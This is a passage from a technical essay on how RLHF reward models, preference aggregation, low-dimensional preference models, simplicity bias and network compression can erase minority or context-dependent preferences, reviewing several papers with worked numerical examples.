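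The distributional models detected the change. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variance in scores when the labels reflected only helpfulness, 77% when they reflected only harmlessness, and 53% when they mixed the two. The researchers also tested pairs in which one reply safely declined a harmful request and the other complied with it. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases. Ranking replies by the bottom 1% of their ten-level distributions cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

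These results come from scoring pairs, without training a chatbot on the new scores. The hidden context was also a choice between two standards, which is simpler than disagreement across a population. Ranking by the bottom of the distribution could even work against minority values. The first version uses a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so it cannot represent a reply that most people tolerate and a few find invaluable. It would give such a reply a wide spread in both directions and rank it lower because a few people valued it highly. The method shows a developer that people disagree about a reply, but it does not identify those people.

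### One winner among several acceptable replies

Forced comparisons also make annotators pick a winner when they find both replies acceptable. Chua and colleagues avoided this in their Malaysian study by asking for a separate verdict on each reply. They drew their topics from nearly 700,000 posts and other utterances on Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three separate calls to language models then produced one reply each. Three people judged the replies to each prompt. They could accept any number of them and gave a short reason for each verdict.

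Participants accepted more than one reply in 70% of the 321 cases. As a result, keeping only the most accepted reply gave a misleading picture of support:

| Reply | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where a majority accepted it | Share of its acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 30% |
| B | 36 | 80 | 55% |
| C | 14 | 73 | 80% |

Reply C looks marginal in the first column, but a majority of judges accepted it almost as often as they accepted the other replies. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three judges accepted a pragmatic reply and two also accepted one that discussed national identity, but choosing a single winner keeps only the pragmatic one.

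On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more replies tied for the most acceptances, so the number of wins depends on how the researchers broke ties. The main result, that 79% of prompts had at least two replies with majority support, is also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each judge had accepted each reply at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79% is therefore evidence that people are often content with several replies, but not that the replies express distinct and legitimate points of view. The evidence for that is in the participants' written reasons, of which Chua and colleagues present a handful of examples.

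The study also did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry score can keep the runner-up, since two replies with the same win rate get equal scores. Reducing the labels to a majority vote can discard it, and so can the next stage of training.

### From a small lead to a near monopoly

That stage trains the policy to maximise the average score minus β times its divergence from the reference model, which is the language model it started as. The ideal solution is the one from Halpern and colleagues, except that β now divides the score instead of multiplying it:

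π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to reply y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Most papers use β in this way, so a small β means that the scores have a strong influence.

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the odds of A are e^((r_A − r_B)/β). A pooled rate of 0.75 gives a score gap of ln 3, so the odds are 3^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 they are 3 to 1, as among the judges. At β = 0.1 they are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. The same formula turns smaller leads into large ones:

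| Judgements that favour A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 54% | 54% | 84% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The second row is the example of the 10% who care ten times as much. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The calculation already assumes a reward model that is perfectly accurate about the pooled rate, so a better one would not help. The same arithmetic also removes harmless variety, such as a near-even split between two synonyms.

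Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They stress a second cause, the reference model. Suppose it writes A 99 times for every B, but 75% of people prefer B. At β = 1, the trained policy still writes A 33 times for every B. At β = 0.1, it writes B almost 600 times for every A. A small β corrects the reference model's bias but exaggerates the majority's preference. A larger β exaggerates it less but keeps more of the bias. Stopping training early reduces these effects but leaves the training target biased.

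Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by generating two replies to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One reply was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, because a reply's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and therefore shrinks as the reply gets longer. The comparison is also limited as evidence about opinions, because a model can word the same opinion in countless ways. The probability of one wording is a poor guide to how often the model expresses that opinion.

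### Matching the split among judges

Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). This average equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a distribution proportional to e^(r(y)), so the ideal policy matches that distribution exactly. With a pooled rate of 0.75, it produces A three times as often as B.

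The plain version of this method produced unnatural text. One reply kept repeating the word "thank". On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344, which means the model was about as uncertain of each next word as if it were choosing among 2,344 equally likely words. Xiao and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible strings, almost all of them meaningless, and that the reward model does not reliably give the meaningless ones low scores. Their working version rewards variety only among replies that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

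They measured success by how far the policy's relative probabilities for two replies diverged from the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of about 29% and 41%. But this measures agreement with a reward model, not with people. Other measurements were less encouraging. In the Llama comparison, replies grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words), and entropy, the measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method was designed to preserve variety.

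*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which tested an entropy term on models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, suggests that the replies were longer because a policy can raise the entropy of its output by writing more.

Slocum and colleagues tested a related method more directly. They split the usual penalty in two, so that one setting controls variety and another controls closeness to the reference model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. For a given level of quality, the replies were more varied than those produced by the standard technique, raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the odds of each possible next word. The method also did better on hard maths problems when the model had many attempts, because a less popular approach is sometimes the one that works. Ordinary training did best on easy and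 medium problems.

The best setting lay between ordinary training and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues' explanation, which also supports averaging, is that a policy reproducing the split among annotators also reproduces their mistakes. Annotators in their dataset disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably error.

### When averaging is the right choice

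If 25% of annotators choose the wrong answer to a sum, a developer wants odds like 59,049 to 1 for the right one. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for proportionality only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Theory also supports averaging over errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every reply, independently of the others, the fitted scores rank replies by average value. But a developer cannot tell from a pooled rate of 0.75 whether the other quarter of the judgements are mistakes or sincere disagreement.

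Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging serves a hypothetical user who resembles nobody. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a single policy will favour directness, and a user can also be in the minority on formality and level of detail. If all three preferences split 60–40 independently, only 22% of people share the majority's preference on all three. One response is to use separate rewards for different groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% in a simulation with three equal groups of raters.

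Separate rewards help only if the system can tell which one to use, and sometimes a deployed model has to give everyone the same answer. Giving each reply as often as people prefer it is then fairer in one sense but worse on average. Among the students who do not mention their income, a chatbot that always gives reply A gives better-off students their preferred reply 80% of the time and low-income students theirs 30% of the time, or 75% overall. If it gives A three times in four and B otherwise, the rates are 65% and 40%, or 62.5% overall. The low-income students gain ten points, but three times in four they still do not hear about the grant. If the chatbot asked about income first, it could match 80% of the better-off students' choices and 70% of the low-income students'.

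## What is merged when preferences are described in few dimensions

A chatbot that knows a student's income can still give the wrong advice if its reward model can't tell the two college replies apart. The small final layer that produces the score, called the score head (g), works only from the embedding φ(x, y) of the prompt x and the reply y, often a list of 2,000 to 4,000 numbers:

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y))

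Two replies with the same embedding get the same score, because g receives the same input for both. Suppose the replies differ only in a sentence about the Pell Grant, and that sentence does not change the embedding. The model then predicts that each reply wins half of the comparisons, no matter what people choose or how many comparisons the developer collects. This hurts everyone with a view about the sentence, including the majority. Real embeddings are long enough that different texts rarely have exactly the same one, but a smooth score head gives nearly identical embeddings almost the same score.

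### Embedding loss and agreement cost

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* works out how much of a reward model's error comes from merging replies. For each pair of replies y and z, it compares three rates:

- p, the pooled rate at which people prefer y to z
- p̃, the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one
- σ(r_y − r_z), the rate that the scores predict

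The excess loss is the loss beyond that of a model that knows every pooled rate. It splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r_y − r_z))

KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in extra bits per choice. The left part is the embedding loss and the right part is the agreement cost. The split is exact because the scores give all merged pairs the same prediction, so only the average rate of those pairs affects how well it can fit.

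The paper's example has three replies, A, B and C. People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each at a rate of 2/3. Three groups of equal size would produce these rates if they ranked the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

Each reply has two binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). An embedding with only the first feature merges A and C, so it must predict a tie between them, although people prefer C two times in three. An embedding with both features separates all three replies, but no scores fit the preference rates. People also prefer A to B and B to C two times in three, and each of these rates requires a score lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. The leads of A over B, B over C and C over A would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero.

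In both cases, predictions are best when all three scores are equal, and each comparison of two different replies then takes about 0.082 bits more than necessary. This excess is entirely embedding loss with one feature and entirely agreement cost with two. The second feature recovers the distinction between A and C, but it cannot improve the predictions because the remaining error comes from disagreement between people. Giving each of the three groups its own scores would remove that error.

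The paper proves lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost for embeddings in general. As an embedding becomes finer, the bound on the loss falls or stays level, while the bound on the cost rises or stays level because the embedding reveals more cycles. Similar bounds hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

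### Tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies

The researchers first tested this on synthetic data, simulating several types of annotator whose preferences combined a consistent ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and noise. Each item had a random binary code, and the embedding kept its first d digits. They then used pretrained sentence encoders to embed items from three sets of human judgements: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot replies in longer conversations). In every set, the two parts moved in opposite directions as the embedding grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

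If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, the coarser one's scores all remain available, so the best possible reward model cannot have a higher loss. A minimum at an intermediate level of detail must therefore come from how the researchers obtained the scores. For reward models, they used gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best scores when there were many to fit. For DPO, they averaged a fixed policy's implied scores within each group of merged replies, without fitting anything.

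Developers' training is imperfect too, so an intermediate size could still work best in practice. But the paper proves that training the embedding and the scores together does not guarantee finding that size. The total loss rose in a synthetic test with ten rounds of training, each of which shifted the data towards high-scoring replies.

A finer embedding helps a minority only until the embedding distinguishes the replies. After that, a single score ranks the replies by Borda count, and a minority that disagrees about them can still be outvoted.

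### Five users in a hundred

Giving people their own scores avoids the vote but requires a description of each person, which developers often keep short as well. A low-rank model describes every person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared dimensions.

Suppose that 95 users value only feature 1 of a reply and 5 users value only feature 2. Their preferences form a table with 95 rows of (1, 0) and 5 rows of (0, 1). In a one-dimensional model, every row is a multiple of one shared pattern. The pattern with the smallest squared error is (1, 0), multiplied by 1 for each of the 95 users and by 0 for each of the 5. This fit explains 95% of the squared variation in the table, but it gives every reply a score of zero for the 5 users, so it predicts a tie in each of their comparisons. A model with a second dimension would describe all 100 users exactly.

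The 5 users' preference disappears only because the model has one dimension too few, so this is erasure by simplicity in the strict sense. The embedding contains both features, what the 5 users want can be inferred from the data, and other users don't outvote them, since the model keeps a separate multiple for each user.

Which group's preferences are lost depends on how strongly each group cares as well as on its size. Strength counts by its square, so if the 5 users cared more than √19 times (about 4.4 times) as strongly as the 95, the best pattern would be (0, 1) and the model would predict no preference for the 95. If the model instead stored the average user and described how each person departs from that average, one dimension would be enough for everybody, because two types of user always lie on a line. With a third type off that line, one dimension would again be too few.

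### Learning a few shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea to language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Take an existing reward model, discard its final score and keep its embedding of 4,096 numbers, which stays fixed.
2. Learn B different weighted sums of these numbers. Each sum is a basis reward, which scores every reply in its own way.
3. Give each user B weights that are at least zero and add up to one. The user's personal score for a reply is the weighted average of its basis rewards.
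4. Fit the basis rewards and everybody's weights together, with a Bradley-Terry model for each user's choices.
5. For a new user, keep the basis rewards fixed and fit only the B weights.

The researchers chose B by cross-validation, trying values from 2 to 50 and keeping the one that best predicted held-out choices. The fit averages the loss within each user first, so a person with four comparisons counts as much as a person with forty. This weighting protects people who supply little data, but not rare types of people.

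The table compares LoRe's accuracy with that of a single score for everyone, tested on new users whose choices were not used to learn the basis rewards.

| Test | New users | Comparisons per new user | One shared score | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
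| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PRISM is the most relevant test because its conversations come from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A gain of ten points from about four comparisons per person suggests that people's preferences share a good deal of structure. PersonalLLM is weaker evidence because its simulated users are mixtures of ten existing reward models, so a low-rank description fits them by construction.

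None of these tests shows what happens to users with unusual preferences. Users were divided at random, so the new ones resemble those who shaped the basis rewards. The results are also averages over users. An average accuracy of 71% could mean 72.1% for most people and 50% (chance) for one user in twenty. Cross-validation on average accuracy can also miss small groups. A dimension that raised accuracy from 50% to 70% for 5% of users would add one point to the average, about as much as LoRe's results varied between random splits. Four comparisons also have only 16 possible outcomes, which limits how finely any method can tell new users apart.

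Requiring weights to be non-negative also limits which preferences can be represented. If every basis reward favours long replies, no weighted average of them favours short ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops this rule so that the model can represent one person disliking what another values. The method keeps the basis rewards and fits weights for new annotators as society's values change. Each personal reward model then ranks the candidate replies, and a vote picks the winner.

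Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who differed in how they weighed care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted models ranked 86% to 91% of reply pairs in the same order as the annotators' true rewards. But the basis rewards were these same six dimensions, so no simulated annotator could hold a value outside them. Freedman also proves a bound on how far the voters can drift from the current population, but the proof represents each person by the closest match that the basis rewards allow. If the basis rewards cannot express a value, that value adds nothing to the measured drift, however many people come to hold it.

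### Principal components of replies

LoRe learns its dimensions from differences between users, whereas Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, find dimensions without knowing who made each choice. In each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the chosen one. They then computed the principal components of these differences, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the differences vary along them. An embedding of 2,048 numbers has 2,048 such directions, and they kept the top 50. Each can serve as a reward in either direction (more humour or less, for example), which makes 100 rewards. To adapt to a new user, the method tests every reward on a few of the user's comparisons and gives more weight to those with a lower loss.

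The researchers tested this on five categories, such as humour and scientific rigour, from Pitis and colleagues' context-dependent comparisons. With five comparisons from each category, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single trained score to 90.0% on a small model, Gemma-2B, and from 84.4% to 93.1% on the larger Llama3-8B. Part of this gain comes from having many rewards to choose from, since 100 random directions with the same adaptation step reached 84.8% on Gemma-2B. Each "user" in the test is a criterion that most people would understand, so the results show that the method can recover neglected criteria, but not that it fits people with unusual preferences.

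Principal components treat minorities differently from the low-rank table of users. Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison reverses the sign of the difference between the replies but not its square, so the components do not depend on who won, apart from a correction for the mean. A minority that always picks the opposite reply therefore contributes to the same component as the majority, and reversing that component's sign describes the minority's preference. Principal components can miss values that depend on rare or small differences between replies. If replies differ by 1 unit on some feature in only one comparison out of 100, the average squared difference is 0.01. If their layout differs by 0.2 units every time, the average is 0.04, so layout ranks higher even if nobody cares about it.

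Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 rewards. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the most meaningful directions come first. They did not examine the thousands of remaining rewards individually, and they leave open whether the last 100 "primarily capture noise or meaningful subtleties". An average over five broad categories could not settle this, because a direction that matters for a narrow value would barely change the average.

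### Borrowing data from other people

Using few dimensions can also help a small group, because other people's data determine most of the model. If a group supplies 1,000 comparisons, fitting its own weight for each of 4,096 embedding numbers would add roughly 20,000 bits to the description, by the rule of (1/2) log2 N bits per parameter. Predicting the group's comparisons can save at most 1,000 bits compared with guessing. Ten weights on shared dimensions would add only about 50 bits. A group with too little data to justify its own reward model can therefore still justify its own weights on shared dimensions. The training method SharedRep-RLHF also uses this idea.

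The PRISM results support this argument. On new users, PAL and VPL, two personalised methods with many more parameters than LoRe, reached 59.0% and 58.2%, while the single shared score reached 61.0%. However, PAL nearly matched LoRe on users whose choices it had trained on.

However, other users' data help a group only with the features they share. If the 5 users in the earlier example also cared about feature 1, data from the other 95 would help the model learn to recognise that feature. The model could learn to recognise feature 2 only from the 5 users' choices.

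### Would complex values need 20 billion demonstrations?

A more sweeping argument is that values with many dimensions would be impossible to learn. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels, and that AI systems can learn human values only because of this compression. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

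The numbers come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a program can learn a task such as driving by watching an expert. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as collisions and the choice of lane. Their method performs nearly as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

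m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward and δ is the probability of failure. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count, and 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and compares 10 features with 1,000. The table gives the results, along with those from a later formula in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

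| Features | Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9 | Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99 | Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million | 108 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 21 billion | 191 million |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. It also says that a ten-dimensional bottleneck would cut that number by a factor of about 200 (177 by the formula). But Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations are enough, so fewer might also work.

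The figure of 21 billion demonstrations also depends on a very strict target. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but ε is an absolute amount of total reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the total can reach 100, so the tolerance is 0.1% of the maximum. Allowing a shortfall of 10% of the maximum reduces the requirement for 1,000 features to about 2.1 million demonstrations.

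Syed and Schapire's tighter analysis shows that the number of features has a much smaller effect on how many demonstrations are needed. The number required is proportional to ln(2k/δ), without the extra factor of k, so 1,000 features require only about 1.8 times as many demonstrations as 10. Each demonstration provides information about all the features at once. The absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most one, so the error in total reward cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature's total. Abbeel and Ng's proof instead combined the errors of all k features, which made the bound grow much faster with k. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, and cite a personal communication from Abbeel.

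Both formulas also assume that the learner knows the features in advance. With human values, finding the features may be the harder part, and a learner limited to ten unknown dimensions would still have to find them. Preferences with few dimensions can also still require a long description. In LoRe, ten basis rewards involve 40,960 numbers, on top of an embedding that took far more data to train. One reply to the post argues that a language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction, but nobody could use one number to explain elephants to an alien that had never heard of them.

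The formulas also do not cover disagreement, because they assume one expert with one set of weights. They guarantee that the learner performs well, but not that it recovers those weights. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the performance of Abbeel and Ng's method can drop by an amount proportional to the largest error in the fit. For the 5 users in the one-dimensional model, that error equals their entire reward, because the model captures none of it.

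The post suggests testing whether values have few dimensions by collecting more and more comparisons and seeing where predictions stop improving. If values have about ten dimensions, the accuracy curve should bend at around 150 comparisons, according to the post. That would be evidence that most of the variation in people's choices is simple. But in the example of the 100 users, a one-dimensional model that predicted 95 of them perfectly and guessed for the other 5 would reach an average accuracy of 97.5%, and a curve of averages would look almost flat from there. To detect the poor predictions for those 5, the test would need a separate curve for each group of users.

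## Which patterns networks learn first and lose first when shrunk

A reward model can have enough data and dimensions to represent a value and still fail to reflect it, because it has already learned a simpler pattern that explains most of the choices. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first and often rely on them, which is called simplicity bias. Developers may then shrink the trained network to reduce running costs, which can remove patterns that it did learn. Most controlled experiments on these effects used image classifiers, because researchers can decide exactly which patterns an image contains. Fewer experiments have tested these effects on preferences.

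### A digit and a vehicle

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by joining a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To find out which half a network used, the researchers replaced one half with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image, which broke its link with the label.

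Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Scrambling the vehicle photographs did not change their predictions. The photographs were learnable, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, gives the intuitive explanation that examples a network already gets right barely change its weights. With a logistic loss, an example's gradient with respect to the scores has size 1 − σ(m), where m is the network's lead for the correct label. This is 0.5 when m = 0 and about 0.007 when m = 5. Once the digit gives every image a lead of 5, almost no training signal is left for learning from the photographs. Bradley-Terry training uses the same loss, with m as the score difference between the chosen and rejected replies. A pattern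 that explains most choices therefore weakens the training signal for any second pattern that usually agrees with it.

Ignoring the photographs did no harm as long as digits and vehicles matched, but in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple clue was less accurate than the complex ones. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on one of them was enough to classify 95% of inputs correctly. Any of the other numbers could be used to classify every input correctly, but only if the network learned six cut-offs. The networks relied entirely on the simple number and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. When the researchers removed that number, the same networks learned the complex clues from the same amount of data and reached 100%. With the simple number present, most networks fitted more than 99% of their training examples, so they had apparently memorised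 the ambiguous ones instead of learning a rule that covered them.

The break-even rule for description length is one possible explanation. The simple number left only 10% of the examples undecided, so adding the complex clue could save only about 0.1 bits per example, compared with 1 bit if the simple number was missing. The complex clue would therefore need roughly ten times as much data to save as many bits as its description takes. If so, more data might have made the networks switch, as Marty and colleagues' networks did. The same applies to a minority's value when a majority pattern already predicts most of the choices.

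Yunis found a way to make a small network use the photographs. The method trains a network and finds the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, which are the input patterns that the layer responds to most. It then trains a new network that cannot use those directions, adds the new network's strongest directions to the list of blocked directions, and repeats. In the first round, swapping in the other class's digit made nearly every prediction wrong, while swapping the vehicle had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the vehicle made more than 60% of predictions wrong. The networks started using the vehicles only after the list had blocked all but the finest details of the digits. They also made more mistakes on ordinary test images, because vehicles are harder to tell apart.

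This method doesn't require anyone to name the neglected pattern in advance, which would be useful for values that developers haven't thought of. But it did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten image networks and tested what they had learned on a different set of categories. Blocking directions gave 30.4% accuracy, barely more than the 29.8% from ten networks trained independently. Penalising each new network for representing images the same way as earlier ones raised accuracy to 35.7%. In language models, no version of this penalty improved on independent training.

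### When the simpler pattern wins the early race

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for a network to learn a shortcut before the rule that works for everyone:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, β_s is the strength of the shortcut feature, and β_c is the strength of the core feature, which always agrees with the label. In the main example, a set of bird photographs, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so the background is the shortcut and the bird is the core feature. The factor 2α − 1 appears because the examples where the shortcut is wrong cancel some of those where it is right, leaving a net share of α − (1 − α).

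Suppose 90% of students are better off and all choose the college reply that omits the Pell Grant, while the other 10% are low-income and all choose the reply that mentions it. Every prompt states the student's income. "Omits the grant" is a shortcut that fits 90% of choices, while "suits this student's income" is the core feature and fits all of them. With α = 0.9, β_s = 2 and β_c = 1, the left-hand side is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is more than 1, so the shortcut wins. The shortcut wins here whenever it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. If low-income students made up 40% of the data, it would have to be more than five times as strong, and if the groups were equal in size, it could never win.

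Fazla and Hashemi prove that, when the condition holds, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69) for majority examples and above it for minority examples. Random guessing gives a loss of exactly ln 2, so during this period the model would do worse than chance on the low-income students' choices. Those choices would also look like mistakes, so a developer who cleaned the data by discarding the comparisons with the highest losses would mostly remove theirs.

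The theorem does not cover what happens after this period, and it applies to a simplified mathematical model of a network. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the two strengths as unknown quantities, so nobody can put measured values for a real reward model into the formula.

The type of network also matters. Most reward models are transformers, the standard design for language models. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler design, on strings of bits. The correct answer depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd number of ones. Changing any one of those bits reversed the answer, which is an extreme form of context dependence. The transformers coped better with noisy labels but struggled to learn long versions of the rule, even with plenty of data, whereas the perceptrons kept improving as the data grew. The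 transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, so they probably didn't struggle for lack of capacity. However, they also used different learning rates and regularisation from the perceptrons, and they lacked the pretraining that a reward model normally has.

### Separating simplicity from group size

In Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a shortcut can win because it is strong or because it fits a large group. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, removed the effect of size by giving every group the same number of examples. They then compared two gaps:

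estimated disparity = accuracy on the easy group after training on it alone − accuracy on the hard group after training on it alone

observed disparity = accuracy on the easy group − accuracy on the hard group, after training one model on both

The amplification factor k is the observed disparity divided by the estimated one. Suppose separate models reach 95% on the easy group and 85% on the hard one, while a joint model reaches 94% and 82%. The estimated disparity is 10 points and the observed one is 12, so k is 1.2. A k above 1 means that joint training has widened the existing gap.

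One controlled test used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs sorted into categories. The researchers measured how well a network separated each pair of categories, then combined an easy pair with a hard one into a single two-way task. For example, one answer covered flowers and medium-sized mammals, and the other covered aquatic mammals and carnivores. Each answer was equally common in the easy and hard groups, so knowing an image's group did not help to predict its answer. ResNet-18, a standard network, learned the easy group's training images sooner and eventually classified both groups' training images perfectly. On new images, the hard group lagged the easy group by more than training on each pair separately had predicted. The joint model had seen more images in total, so a shortage of data does not explain the wider gap.

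Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. The gap may have been narrower for LeNet only because it did poorly on everything. Bell and Sagun found that the simpler models generally had low overall accuracy, and suggest that some could not learn the task well enough to favour either group.

Several of their other results do not fit a simple story in which more simplicity always means more disparity:

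| Change to ResNet-18 | Effect on k |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | Fell to almost 1 |
| Longer training | Peaked at about 1.2 early on, then settled slightly above 1 |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Almost none |
| A penalty that steers the output's sensitivity to the input towards a target | Fell below 1 at every target tested |

The first two rows support the idea that limited capacity and short training hurt the harder group. But Bell and Sagun cite earlier work by Sagawa and co-authors, who found that larger networks usually rely more on shortcuts, and that this reverses as groups become balanced. A bigger reward model may therefore help a minority only if the minority supplies enough of the data.

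The result for weight decay surprised Bell and Sagun, who expected a penalty on complexity to favour the easy group. Yunis found that weight decay does simplify networks in one sense, by concentrating each weight matrix in fewer dimensions. This kind of simplicity apparently doesn't have to widen the gap between groups. The last row is also hard to interpret. Low targets should push the network towards simpler functions and high targets towards more complex ones, but k fell in both cases. A lower k can also come with worse accuracy for everyone, as it did with LeNet.

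Bell and Sagun then tested two datasets of real photographs. One of them, FairFace, contains faces labelled with the age and race that annotators perceived. They gave each racial group the same number of images and the same mix of ages, and trained ResNet-18 to choose among nine age ranges. The model did worst on faces labelled Black, and the observed gap between this group and each other group exceeded the estimated gap in all but one case. But joint training narrowed every gap between faces labelled white and the other groups. A developer who knew only that a model amplifies disparities overall could not have told which groups would be worse off.

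Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world. With the same number of images from each income quartile, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quartile and each of the other three. This evidence is weaker because Bell and Sagun could not match the mix of objects across quartiles and the network started from features learned on another dataset.

Balancing the data was not enough in either case, but the gaps shrank when faces labelled Black outnumbered those in each of the other groups by 1.6 to 1. Sampling the same images twice as often also helped, though less.

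These were all image classifiers. A developer could apply the method to preferences by training a separate reward model on each group and another on everyone. The gap between the separate and joint models would be harder to interpret, because two groups can prefer different replies to the same prompt, whereas each photograph in Bell and Sagun's study had only one label. To rule out the possibility that the larger group's preferences overrode the smaller group's, the test would have to use comparisons on which the groups agree, or include group membership in the input.

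### What pruned image classifiers forget

A developer can shrink a trained network in three main ways. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of the larger one.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned and quantised networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether the change in each class's accuracy differed from the average change.

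| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

At the significance level used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance, so the 16-bit figure is close to what we would expect if there were no effect. Heavy pruning clearly affected some classes more than others. Some gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

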